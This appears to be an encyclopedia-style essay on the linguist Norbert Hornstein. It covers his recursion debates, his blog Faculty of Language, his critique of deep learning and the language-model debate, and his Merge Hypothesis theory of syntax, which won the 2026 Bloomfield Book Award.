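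Stephen Levinson had equated recursion with centre-embedding, the pattern in "the mouse the cat bit ran away", and pointed out that speakers of Kayardild, an Australian language, can embed only one level deep. Watumull and colleagues answered that such a limit is arbitrary. A system of arithmetic limited to two decimals of π, they argued, would not change the rule for calculating it. They said the same of Everett's description of the longest possible Pirahã sentence, and drew a comparison with the Walbiri of Australia, who had the capacity to count despite having no conventional series of number words.

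Their definition also raised the standard for animal studies. In 2004 Fitch and Hauser had reported that tamarin monkeys could pick up a pattern of alternating syllables, but not a pattern in which a run of one kind of syllable is followed by an equally long run of another. Other researchers then trained birds and baboons on similar patterns, sometimes over thousands of rewarded trials, and some concluded that recursion is not uniquely human. Watumull and colleagues objected that children do not learn language under such conditions. An animal would have to show all three properties spontaneously, including by generalizing to new examples.

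In *When linguists talk mathematical logic* (2014), the philosopher Lobina called their account of recursion "wholly mistaken" and said they had misread the mathematical sources, beginning with the Gödel passage on which they based the three criteria.

The distinction between a rule and its results is still sound, and it defeats the simplest form of the argument from Pirahã. But it also means that a language with a finite number of sentences would count as recursive if its speakers used a rule rather than a memorised list, so no description of a language's sentences could show that the language lacks recursion. The hypothesis is easier to test on other species, or by asking whether Pirahã children can learn Portuguese.

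*1000 Ways To Misrepresent Noam Chomsky* (2016), an article in Current Affairs, includes a joke about that last test. A student bursts in to tell Chomsky about a language without recursion. Chomsky asks whether its speakers can learn Portuguese, hears that they can, and turns back to his computer. Hornstein wrote the article with Nathan J. Robinson, according to the University of Maryland's *Norbert in Current Affairs on Chomsky* (2016). They were answering two hostile books: Tom Wolfe's *The Kingdom of Speech*, which relied on Everett, and Chris Knight's *Decoding Chomsky*.

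Hornstein and Robinson wrote in a magazine that Chomsky never believed that all languages have recursion, only that all people can acquire languages that do. Yet Hornstein and his co-authors had concluded in 2014 that the grammars of all natural languages are recursive. The two statements are compatible only if "recursion" in the magazine means embedding, a usage Hornstein had condemned in the 2014 paper.

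Hornstein and Robinson's answer to Knight is better. Knight accused Chomsky of denying that speakers belong to communities and traditions. They replied that Chomsky looks for properties of language that do not vary with culture, which does not require denying that cultures vary. The article is weaker on motives. They complained that Chomsky's opponents discuss his motives instead of his arguments, but then suggested that both opponents wanted to destroy him because his ideas threatened their life's work.

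### Faculty of Language

Hornstein started the blog Faculty of Language in 2012. In July 2013 he posted on five days out of eight. By late 2017 the pace was about one post a week, and after 2019 new posts became rare.

Other linguists, including Omer Preminger and Thomas Graf, also wrote there. In 2013 Tim Hunter, who had trained at Maryland, explained how he and Chris Dyer had added probabilities to a formal version of minimalist grammar. Earlier methods converted the grammar into another format and attached the probabilities to that, but Hunter and Dyer attached them to operations such as Merge. They did this so that statistical success would count as evidence for those operations. Hornstein introduced the post by saying that grammarians should not fear statistics.

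His own posts were long, quick and combative. He shortened generative grammar to "GG" and empiricists and rationalists to "Es" and "Rs", and he made jokes and many typing errors. When he wrote that all students of learning were "waste deep" in innate machinery, misspelling "waist", a reader asked whether he meant the Augean stables. He also wrote about universities, suggesting that if online courses were as good as their promoters claimed, Harvard and Yale should be the first to replace their teaching with them.

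Hornstein often distinguished linguistics from what he called philology. A philologist tries to describe a particular language faithfully, while a linguist looks for the principles behind all languages. He also drew this distinction in his 2014 interview, *Touring the Language Faculty*. The host agreed that the two aims often diverge but thought that each needs the other, because descriptions provide the facts that a theory has to account for, and theory provides the categories for describing them.

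Hornstein thought that other sciences also undervalued explanation. In *Is science broken/breaking?*, a November 2017 post, he discussed a paper that attributed unreliable research to competition for jobs and money. He replied that physicists and chemists face the same pressures, yet the problem seemed worst in fields with little theory, such as social psychology. He argued that a good theory makes false results easier to spot, and that without one the only protection is the researcher's honesty. This is plausible, but he gave no figures comparing the fields.

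He was harsher about work on language. After Cambridge University Press published *The Language Myth*, Vyvyan Evans's attack on universal grammar, Hornstein called the book "junk" and said in 2015 that the publisher owed generative grammar an apology. He also criticised the journal *Language* for planning an extended discussion of it. Some of his opponents were usage-based linguists, who think that children build grammar out of the expressions they hear. In 2016 Paul Ibbotson and Michael Tomasello argued in *Scientific American* that general abilities, such as forming categories and understanding other people's intentions, are enough for this. Jeff Lidz replied on the blog that such abilities do not by themselves explain the facts about possible and impossible sentences that led linguists to propose universal grammar.

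The online magazine Inference lists Hornstein among its contributors. In *Inference to some great provocations* (2017), he recommended four of its pieces to linguists, including one by Chomsky. The magazine also published *The Recovery of Case*, an essay by Berlinski and Uriagereka (2016) about a letter that Jean-Roger Vergnaud sent to Chomsky and Lasnik in 1977. Vergnaud's ideas on case arrived too late for the paper Chomsky and Lasnik were finishing, but became part of their later work.

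### The complaint from descriptive linguists

Hornstein gave several interviews about these matters, including one, listed in *Interview Links*, for Fabian Corver's series "Understanding Chomsky". In 2022 the philosopher Brian Leiter posted on his blog about another, under the heading *Norbert Hornstein (Maryland) on linguistics, rationalism, Chomsky, and more*, and asked knowledgeable readers to respond.

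A descriptive linguist who signed as Nqabutho wrote the fullest criticism. Hornstein had said that such linguists see no need to follow recent Chomskyan work, and Nqabutho agreed, because that work has little to do with describing languages. Chomsky studies the individual speaker, while descriptive linguists study the norms of a community, which exist before any new speaker arrives, and how those norms arose. Nqabutho also thought that Chomsky neglects what sentences express. A sentence and its translation usually differ slightly in what they convey, and a theory of syntax alone does not explain the difference. Nqabutho also asked what Merge is in the physical world. If it is a biological event, something should connect it to the thought that a sentence expresses.

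The philosopher John Collins replied that he, Paul Pietroski and Michael Glanzberg had all worked on language and the world from a position close to Chomsky's. Hornstein's defenders did not quite agree on what kind of thing Merge is. Collins argued that linguists may treat it as real as long as hypotheses that use it explain things, just as Newton did not need to know what causes gravity. Another reader, who studies speech, answered more modestly that Merge is a mathematical function that describes what speakers know, and that nobody claims they carry it out while speaking. A later reply added that it might still affect processing.

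None of them disputed that community norms and their history lie outside the programme. One reader, a former descriptive linguist who had moved to theoretical computer science, now found Chomsky's approach compelling but still thought it had little to offer for tasks like describing what particular words mean. That view seems fair. The complaint counts against calling generative grammar's subject "linguistics" and everything else "philology", since the history of a community's norms also needs explaining, but it does not show that generative grammar is wrong about its own subject.

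### The case against deep learning

In 1976 Hornstein had criticised AI programs that used hand-written rules. By 2018 the leading method was deep learning, in which a network with many layers of simple units adjusts its connections to fit large amounts of data. He argued that deep learning could not be an adequate theory of the mind.

In *What's innate?* (November 2018), Hornstein ascribed two claims to empiricists. One is associationism, the view that ideas connect only by association, for instance because they often occur together. The other is perceptualism, the view that every idea comes from the senses or consists of ideas that do. He reasoned that if both are true, the mind needs only one general method of learning, because all it does is track how often sensations occur. But early twentieth-century philosophers had tried to reduce all concepts to sense data and failed. Hornstein saw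 deep learning as the same project with pixels in place of sense data.

He had made a related argument on January 10, in *An update on Empiricism vs Rationalism debates*. Brenden Lake and three colleagues had proposed that machines would learn as people do only if they built causal models of the world, starting from an intuitive grasp of physics and psychology. People can learn a new written character from very few examples, far fewer than the neural networks of the time needed. Hornstein agreed, but scolded them for saying only that it was "unclear" whether networks could acquire such models. He thought it obvious that a system limited to matching patterns in its input would never arrive at the concepts of cause and goal, because nobody can observe either one directly.

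Two weeks later, in *Gary Marcus on deep learning* (2018), Hornstein discussed two papers by the psychologist Gary Marcus. Marcus granted that networks are excellent at building letters out of lines and words out of letters, but said they are bad at referring to the parts of a larger whole, which a grammar must do to move a phrase. He said they also extrapolate badly. People who see a few numbers go into a machine and come out unchanged will expect the same of any number, because they can state a rule over a variable. Hornstein compared the networks' method to the discovery procedures that Chomsky had rejected in 1957.

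Marcus's other paper was about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat human champions at the board game Go. The developers had described a later version as learning from a blank slate, but Marcus pointed out that they had built in a good deal, including a procedure for searching ahead through possible moves. Rationalists expect a successful machine to have plenty of built-in structure, so Hornstein counted AlphaGo as support for their view. He suspected that deep learning's advocates were confusing the question of how much structure a machine needs to be given with the question of whether a physical machine can think at all. Anyone who believes that rationalism requires a non-physical mind will count every successful machine against it.

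He was right that a machine's success does not by itself support empiricism, but it is doubtful that his opponents made the confusion he attributed to them. He quoted nobody who made it and called it only "a glimmer of a suspicion". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who had debated Marcus, wanted to find a general learning principle that needs little innate machinery, which is an answer to the second question.

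Hornstein's November post also undercuts his use of AlphaGo. In January he had asked which structure is built in and how much, but in November he dropped the second question for two reasons. Every learner needs a learning mechanism that it has not learned, so even empiricists accept some innate structure. Asking how much also gives an advantage from the start to the side that assumes less. He now said that the question was what kind of structure is built in. But then finding some built-in structure in AlphaGo does not count against empiricism, because every learner has some. Look-ahead search is useful in many games and is no evidence for anything as specific as UG. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaGo's successors without having the rules of Go programmed in, though it too searched ahead.

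One reader thought that Hornstein had conceded too much about the amount of built-in structure. Randy Gallistel and Adam King had argued that a network without a memory it can write to and read from must have a separate state ready for everything it might need to remember. An empiricist's network could therefore need more built-in structure than a rationalist's computer.

Some deep learning researchers were themselves asking for more structure. In November 2017, Hornstein reposted a report by William Matchin, a neuroscientist and former Maryland student, on a lecture by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. Bengio said that a network may correctly name the animal in a picture, then get it badly wrong after a change too small for people to see. Children don't make such mistakes, although they have far less data, so he proposed building in some knowledge to guide the network. Matchin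 recognised the argument from the poverty of the stimulus and wrote that he nearly fell out of his seat. The logic is the same, but Bengio's example is about vision. It supports innate structure of some kind, which Hornstein said nobody disputes, but leaves open whether any of it is specific to language.

### Language models and the later debate

In his November post, Hornstein wrote that there is no way to extract combinatorial structure from devices that track features of their environment. Language models have since provided a way to test this claim. They are networks that learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text, without being given a grammar, and they now write fluent, grammatical prose. In 2020 Alex Warstadt and colleagues published 67 sets of paired English sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and in most sets models now do well at picking the acceptable sentence.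 Large models are trained on far more text than any child hears. But in a competition that began in 2023, researchers trained models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child may have heard by early adolescence, and the best models still learned much of the grammar covered by such tests.

Hornstein's claim about what networks can learn was therefore wrong. He could answer, as Marcus did about AlphaGo, that engineers designed the networks carefully. Most language models are transformers, which can use any earlier word when processing the current one. But transformers also work well on images and proteins, so this structure is not specific to language. Hornstein's standard in November was the kind of structure a learner needs. By that standard, this is evidence for the empiricist side, though only about machines.

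Piantadosi (2024) goes further, arguing that language models are genuine theories of language, that they have bypassed Chomsky's framework, and that they undermine strong claims of innateness. He thinks language models support explanations of grammar based on graded statistical patterns and memorised constructions. His chapter appeared in a volume honouring Everett.

Roni Katzir had already replied to an earlier version in *Large Language Models and Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023). He argues that the models fail every standard test of a theory of human linguistic knowledge. For example, speakers can tell an improbable sentence from an ungrammatical one. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", from *Syntactic Structures*, is bizarre but grammatical. A model that learns only which words are likely has no separate way to represent this distinction. Katzir illustrated his points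 with GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, but said that they do not depend on how any one model behaves. He also remarked that a model can become so complex that one might as well use a living child. Piantadosi's models show that a certain kind of learner can succeed. To explain how children learn, Piantadosi would also need to show that they learn in a similar way and that the models have difficulty with the same things.

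Researchers have begun to test the second requirement with artificial languages that no human community could have, such as versions of English with the words reversed or shuffled. Chomsky had said language models would learn these as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Katzir and his colleagues later compared more languages and found no consistent difference between possible and impossible ones. The question is still open and is close to the one Hornstein said empiricists and rationalists should be arguing about.

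Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2026) reject both the view that language models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. They treat the models as working proof that graded, usage-based learning can achieve a lot, and as systems on which linguists can test ideas about structure and learning. Portelance and Jasbi are more favourable to Chomsky. They argue that language models are generative models in his original sense, and could even help linguists develop the discovery procedures he described in 1957.

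Generative linguists also disagree about what the models mean for them. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, complains that after thirty years minimalists still do not apply their basic structure-building operations consistently, and so are poorly placed to answer the challenge. Ramchand (2025), responding in *Is it the end of Generative linguistics as we know it?*, asks whether the models undermine any core generative belief and whether they amount to a rival theory. These questions need separate answers because a model could refute a claim about what is learnable without explaining why human languages are as they are.

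Hornstein has made no easily found public statement about large language models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In 2018 he wrote that deep learning would need "serious supplementation" to get off the ground, but it is unknown whether he still thinks so.

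## From A Theory of Syntax to The Merge Hypothesis (2009–2026)

Since about 2009, Hornstein's technical work has mostly concerned why universal grammar has the properties it does. He looks for the answer partly in evolution. Humans are the only apes with language, and he accepts the estimate that they acquired it about 100,000 years ago and that it has not changed in any essential way since. He argues that only a small change in the mind could have produced it so recently. The grammar GB describes, with its separate modules and many principles peculiar to language, would have required a large one.

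### Concatenate, Copy and Label

In *A Theory of Syntax* (2009), Hornstein proposed three basic operations. Concatenate joins two expressions, and Copy duplicates one. A phrase moves when the grammar copies it and concatenates the copy with the sentence built so far. Label gives a combination the category of one of its parts, which is why "eat apples" behaves like a verb. According to the University of Maryland's summary of the book, only Label is distinctive to language. If our ancestors could already join and copy things in other kinds of thinking, evolution only had to add Label.

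Label also explains how sentences can grow without limit. Concatenate applies to words, and "eat apples" is not a word. Once Label makes it equivalent to the verb "eat", it can combine with something else, and the result can combine again. Hornstein described this using terms from modular arithmetic, in which 15 and 27 both count as 3 on a twelve-hour clock. Likewise, a phrase of any length counts as exactly one of the words inside it, so it has only one label.

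Chomsky hopes to explain much of universal grammar through principles of efficient computation. In *A program for the Minimalist Program*, Hornstein argued that efficiency is welcome but that whether an operation is specific to language matters more. An efficient operation that people use only for language would still need its own evolutionary explanation.

The evolutionary premises are open to doubt. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson argued in 2013 that language is at least half a million years old, which would leave far more time for gradual change. In 2020 Bart de Boer and three colleagues, including Cedric Boeckx, Hornstein's co-author on control, calculated that several mutations with moderate benefits are a more likely route to language than one mutation with a very large benefit. The single mutation would spread easily if it occurred, but it is very unlikely to occur. If they are right,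 evolution gives much less reason to expect a universal grammar with a single special operation, though the ordinary scientific preference for simpler theories would still be a reason to propose one.

### Why minimalism disappointed linguists

In "The Minimalist Program after 25 Years" (2018), Hornstein wrote that conventional wisdom considered the program a failure, though he had only anecdotal evidence of this. He thought the program was a tremendous success and that its critics had misunderstood its aims.

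He explained the mistake more fully that September in a reply to Martin Haspelmath, a linguist who compares languages and rejects innate grammar. Haspelmath had observed that Chomsky and Hornstein now attributed so little to universal grammar that their views no longer fitted what most generative grammarians did. Hornstein (2018) agreed in *Generative grammar's Chomsky Problem*. He wrote that in the GB period, the same research could serve both philologists and linguists, as he distinguished them. Linguists had to examine reflexives or questions in particular languages to find out what rules a mind allows, and this work also produced good descriptions.

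Minimalists start from the results of that work. Hornstein estimated that by the mid-1990s generative linguists had found 25 to 35 universals that were roughly correct. Even if minimalists succeed in deriving these from simpler assumptions, the new theory may cover exactly the same sentences as the old one. Hornstein compared this to research on islands, which John Ross described in the 1960s. Chomsky later accepted the description and looked for a reason behind it. Someone who mainly wants to describe a language gains little from such work.

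Hornstein also conceded that many linguists, perhaps most, doubt that the universals are even approximately right. This weakens his charge of misunderstanding, because a linguist who thinks GB was wrong can understand the minimalist program and still consider it premature.

One reader of the post offered another explanation. Chomsky had set out the program and also proposed specific replacements for parts of GB, and this reader thought the replacements were getting worse. The reader singled out Chomsky's recent theory of labels, which they thought discarded what linguists had learned in the 1980s. Syntacticians who judged minimalism by these proposals could reasonably conclude that it was losing ground.

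### The Fundamental Principle of Grammar

In *The Extended Merge Hypothesis and the Fundamental Principle of Grammar* (2021), Hornstein generalized his own proposal. His Fundamental Principle is that two expressions can have a grammatical relation only if they have merged. This implies what he calls the Strong Merge Hypothesis, that Merge establishes every grammatical relation. If it is right, everything that GB divided among separate modules results from one operation. Hornstein credits the idea to the linguist Samuel Epstein, who published a version in 1999, and to the philosopher John Collins, who published another in 2007.

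Merge, as Hornstein defines it, joins two expressions and labels the result with one of them. "The king hugged the queen" shows why he needs the label. "Hugged" first merges with "the queen", which gives:

{V hugged, the queen}

The V shows that the whole phrase counts as a verb. "The king" also needs a relation to the verb, since he is the one who hugs. But Merge may not alter anything it has already built, so it cannot merge "the king" with "hugged" inside the phrase, only with the phrase as a whole. Because the phrase has the verb's label, Hornstein counts this as merging with the verb. Without labels, his principle would allow verbs to have objects but not subjects.

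Some of the best evidence for the principle comes from how one word restricts the choice of another. English speakers say "proud of" but "pride in", a contrast Hornstein takes from the linguist Jason Merchant. The "for" in "John prefers for Mary to leave" requires "to", while the "that" in "John said that Mary left" requires a tensed verb. The subject between "for" and "to" can be any length, as in "for the three children who live next door to leave". Yet "for" places no requirement on the subject, even though the subject is nearer than "to".

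On Hornstein's account, "for" merges with a clause labelled by "to", so "to" is the only part of the clause it can have a relation with. Many minimalists also use an operation called Agree, which can link a word to something deep inside a phrase. Hornstein argues that if words could select their neighbours through Agree, "for" should be able to require a particular kind of subject. He admits that a linguist could stipulate that Agree does not work this way, but thinks that this gives up the explanation.

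Hornstein has to do without Agree everywhere, however, which is harder in a sentence such as "There seem to be three problems." The verb "seem" is plural because "three problems" is plural, but the two are in different clauses and have not visibly merged. He has to suppose that "three problems" moves up silently.

The principle also requires movement between a reflexive and its antecedent. Hornstein derives "Mary believed herself to have won" as he had derived control, except that speakers pronounce the lower copy of "Mary", as "herself". If reflexives, raising and control all involve the same short movement, they should be possible in the same places. In English, each can reach into an infinitive but not into a tensed clause:

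| Relation | Infinitive | Tensed clause (ungrammatical) |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Mary believed herself to have won | Mary believed herself had won |
| Raising | Mary was believed to have won | Mary was believed had won |
| Control | Mary expects to win | Mary expects will win |

The match is good evidence that the three have something in common. But "Mary expects to win" and "Mary expects herself to win" now involve the same movement, so something else has to determine whether the lower copy is silent. Hornstein suggests that principles of pronunciation might distinguish them but does not state any.

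He assumed throughout the paper that GB's generalizations were accurate. He did not consider evidence against them, and complained that some reviewers had got lost in it. He ended by saying he was "somewhat skeptical" that the hypothesis could overcome its many empirical problems, but he considered it worth pursuing because a great deal would follow from few assumptions.

### The Merge Hypothesis

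The paper was an advertisement for a book, *The Merge Hypothesis: A Theory of Aspects of Syntax*, which Cambridge University Press published in February 2024. The subtitle alludes to Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Hornstein joked in the book that he could also have called it "Minimalism: Footnotes to GB".

He presents generative grammar as a series of three questions. Linguists first asked what rules a speaker must know to produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences. Once they had examples of such rules, they could ask what allows a child to acquire any human grammar. GB was an answer to that question, and it let them ask why the capacity to acquire grammars has the structure that GB describes. The first chapter, *A Whig History of Generative Grammar*, acknowledges that the real history was less orderly. Hornstein describes such accounts as "history we can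 use", a phrase he borrows from Elan Dresher, his co-author in 1976.

A large universal grammar makes the second question easier to answer and the third harder. A child who starts with rich knowledge of grammar has less to learn, but that knowledge is harder for evolution to produce. Hornstein calls the two questions Plato's Problem and Darwin's Problem. He proposes to keep GB as an accurate description and derive its principles from one simple addition to a mind whose other abilities are not specific to language. The child would still have everything GB provides, but evolution would not have had to supply each principle separately.

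The chapter lists 33 "laws of grammar" as targets. They include the restrictions on islands, the difference between raising and control, and the fact that every phrase has a head, the word that determines its category. Hornstein distinguishes these laws from the theories that explain them. He argues that linguists have replaced their theories several times but kept the laws, much as physicists kept the gas laws when they developed statistical mechanics.

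One law on the list is that subjects start out inside the verb phrase. In "The students have all left," for example, many linguists think that "the students" started next to "all" and moved to the front without it. Under Hornstein's principle, "the students" has to merge with a phrase labelled by the verb to be understood as the ones who left, so it cannot start at the front of the sentence, outside the verb phrase. If a verb could assign theta roles through Agree, the subject could start at the front and the law would need another explanation.

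Another law concerns the choice between reflexives and pronouns. "John washed himself" means that John washed John, but in "John washed him" the pronoun has to refer to someone else. In "John believes that Mary washed him", "him" can be John, and "himself" is impossible. In 1963 Robert Lees and Edward Klima derived these facts with two rules. The first changes a repeated "John" to "himself" if both are in the same clause, so "John washed John" becomes "John washed himself". The second then turns any remaining repeated "John" into a pronoun. GB replaced these rules with two principles, one requiring a reflexive to have an antecedent nearby and the other forbidding a pronoun from having one nearby.

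In both theories, linguists built the division into the rules. Hornstein tries to derive it from two kinds of movement. A reflexive results when a phrase moves a short distance directly from one theta position to another. A pronoun results when the phrase first passes through the edge of its clause, where question words also go. In "Everyone said that Mary likes him", for example, "everyone" would start as the object of "likes", move to the edge of the lower clause, and then become the subject of "said". Since a phrase either stops at the edge or does not, the same movement cannot produce both a reflexive and a pronoun.

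This is elegant, but it depends on a distinction between the two kinds of movement that Hornstein admits nobody understands well. The division is also imperfect, since people say both "John saw a snake near him" and "John saw a snake near himself". Hornstein thinks such exceptions are only apparent.

Islands are a more serious problem. If pronouns depend on movement, a pronoun inside an island should not be able to have an antecedent outside it. This prediction looks wrong for sentences like "Every student left because the teacher insulted him", which can mean that each student left because the teacher insulted that student. The "because" clause is an island, so "Who did Mary leave because the teacher insulted?" is unacceptable. Hornstein acknowledged in 2021 that his account predicts island effects for pronouns, and said he had argued in unpublished work that they exist.

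In the last part of the book, Hornstein returns to his 2009 claim that labelling, not the joining of expressions, is special to language. On this view, all the other principles reflect more general features of thought or computation. But he says he mostly cannot identify these features, and offers only reasons to hope that someone will. This leaves a large gap in his answer to Darwin's Problem. Until linguists find the same principles at work outside language, they cannot know that only one new thing had to evolve.

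### Grammar without labels

In 1995 Chomsky considered the simplest possible form of Merge, in which joining X and Y yields just the set {X, Y}. He rejected it because the systems that interpret and pronounce a phrase need to know whether it is a noun phrase or a verb phrase. Collins and Seely (2026), in *Labeling Without Labels*, argue that they can find this out without labels. (This Collins is Chris Collins of New York University, not the philosopher.)

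In an earlier version, Collins and Seely illustrate this with "the picture of Bill", whose structure is {the, {picture, {of, Bill}}}. "The" needs to combine with a noun. A search through the rest of the phrase finds "picture" before "Bill", so "picture" meets the requirement. They argue that Chomsky's 2013 labelling procedure works in the same way, finding the nearest word and using its category without adding a label to anything. This approach can also explain why some phrases have to move, since in certain structures the search finds no single nearest word until one phrase has moved.

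Hornstein had responded to this line of argument in 2021, writing that linguists who take labels out of Merge still have to determine categories later, by a more complicated procedure. They also need Agree, which he can do without. His example with "for" is difficult for them too. In "for it to leave", a search from "for" reaches the single word "it" before "to", so they have to add that a search for "to" ignores pronouns. Barrie (2021) agrees with Hornstein that words need labels to select their neighbours, but argues that movement creates the labels.

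Chris Collins pointed out in 2002 that any grammar must join expressions, but that choosing one of them as the label is an additional step. Hornstein's Merge includes that step, and he does not explain within syntax which part provides the label. His account of selection is simpler, but it relies on a more complicated basic operation.

Seely and Hornstein both draw on Epstein's idea that an expression has structural relations only with what it has merged with. Seely argued in 2006 that a label never merges with anything and so can play no part in syntax. Hornstein concludes from much the same idea that syntax is impossible without labels. They disagree about whether merging with a phrase counts as merging with the word that labels it, which Epstein's idea does not settle.

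### Copies and repetitions

In "Mary was hugged", one Mary occupies two positions, as the object of "hugged" and as the subject of the sentence. "Mary hugged Mary" can describe two women with the same name. Linguists call the two occurrences of "Mary" copies in the first sentence and repetitions in the second. A grammar has to distinguish them, because speakers pronounce only one of a pair of copies but both repetitions. Yet a structure such as {Mary, {hugged, Mary}} does not show whether it contains copies or repetitions.

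In *Distinguishing Copies and Repetitions*, Collins and Groat (2026) set three conditions on an account of this distinction. Merge must be the only operation that builds structure, sound and meaning must depend only on words and the structures built from them, and Merge must do no more than form {X, Y}. They conclude that no existing proposal meets all three. In an earlier version, they say that some proposals maintain the distinction, but only by stipulating it.

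Hornstein's theory makes this problem worse. If a phrase can have only one theta role, a second role indicates a second Mary. Hornstein abandoned that restriction to explain control, so he derives "Mary hugged herself" by moving "Mary" from one role to the other. The result has the same structure as "Mary hugged Mary". Labels do not help, because they are the same in both sentences. He could number each word as it enters the sentence, but the numbers would be information that Merge did not create.

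### Haspelmath's question and Adger's answer

Haspelmath returned to the shrinking of universal grammar in a 2021 post about generative linguists who he thought were giving up innateness. *Generative grammar in the 21st century* (2021) reproduces the post's opening, which contrasts the detailed innate structures of Chomsky's earlier theories with growing uncertainty about them. Haspelmath asked whether such linguists were still generative grammarians, and wondered about Hornstein in particular. He also asked how they could keep using the same categories for every language if those categories were not innate.

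In *Are generative grammarians abandoning innateness?*, the syntactician David Adger replied that they were still generative grammarians. He wrote that they use categories such as "determiner phrase" as placeholders for a better theory, and are happy to find that something they had attributed to a language faculty has a more general cause. He quoted Chomsky, who said in 1980 that he was committed only to an "open-mindedness hypothesis" about what is innate.

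Adger's answer explains how a linguist can use a category without claiming that it is innate, but not why the same placeholders should fit unrelated languages, which was the harder part of Haspelmath's question.

Hornstein's position is less vulnerable because he has not given up innateness. He wrote in 2018 that Chomsky "rejects" universal grammar only in the sense that he denies its principles are fundamental and peculiar to language. On this reading, the principles still exist and still need explaining. By this standard, a very small universal grammar is compatible with generative grammar as long as linguists can derive the old principles from it.

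In *Some remarks on goals and achievements of theoretical linguistics*, Haspelmath (2025) considers mid-level generalizations the main contribution of generative grammar, but thinks its claims about innate knowledge have not been supported. Many of Hornstein's 33 laws are generalizations of this kind, so he and Haspelmath agree more than their language suggests. But Hornstein treats the laws as evidence about an inborn faculty. If some of them came instead from how people communicate or how languages change, deriving them from Merge would explain them wrongly.

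### The Bloomfield award and lecture

In October 2025, the Linguistic Society of America announced that *The Merge Hypothesis* had won its 2026 Leonard Bloomfield Book Award, to be presented at the society's January meeting in New Orleans. According to the University of Maryland, the society calls the award the field's highest honour for a single work. It is named after the leading American linguist before Chomsky, who rejected mental explanations of grammar.

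Hornstein gave the Bloomfield Lecture on 20 May 2026, with Merchant as moderator. In his summary for the University of Maryland's *Norbert to give Bloomfield Lecture* (2026), he wrote that he had left the claim about labelling until the end of the book so that readers who reject it could still accept many of the earlier conclusions. Readers can do this if they doubt that labelling was the evolutionary novelty but accept that syntax has labels. Chris Collins and Seely would find it harder, because Hornstein already relies on labels to relate a subject to its verb.
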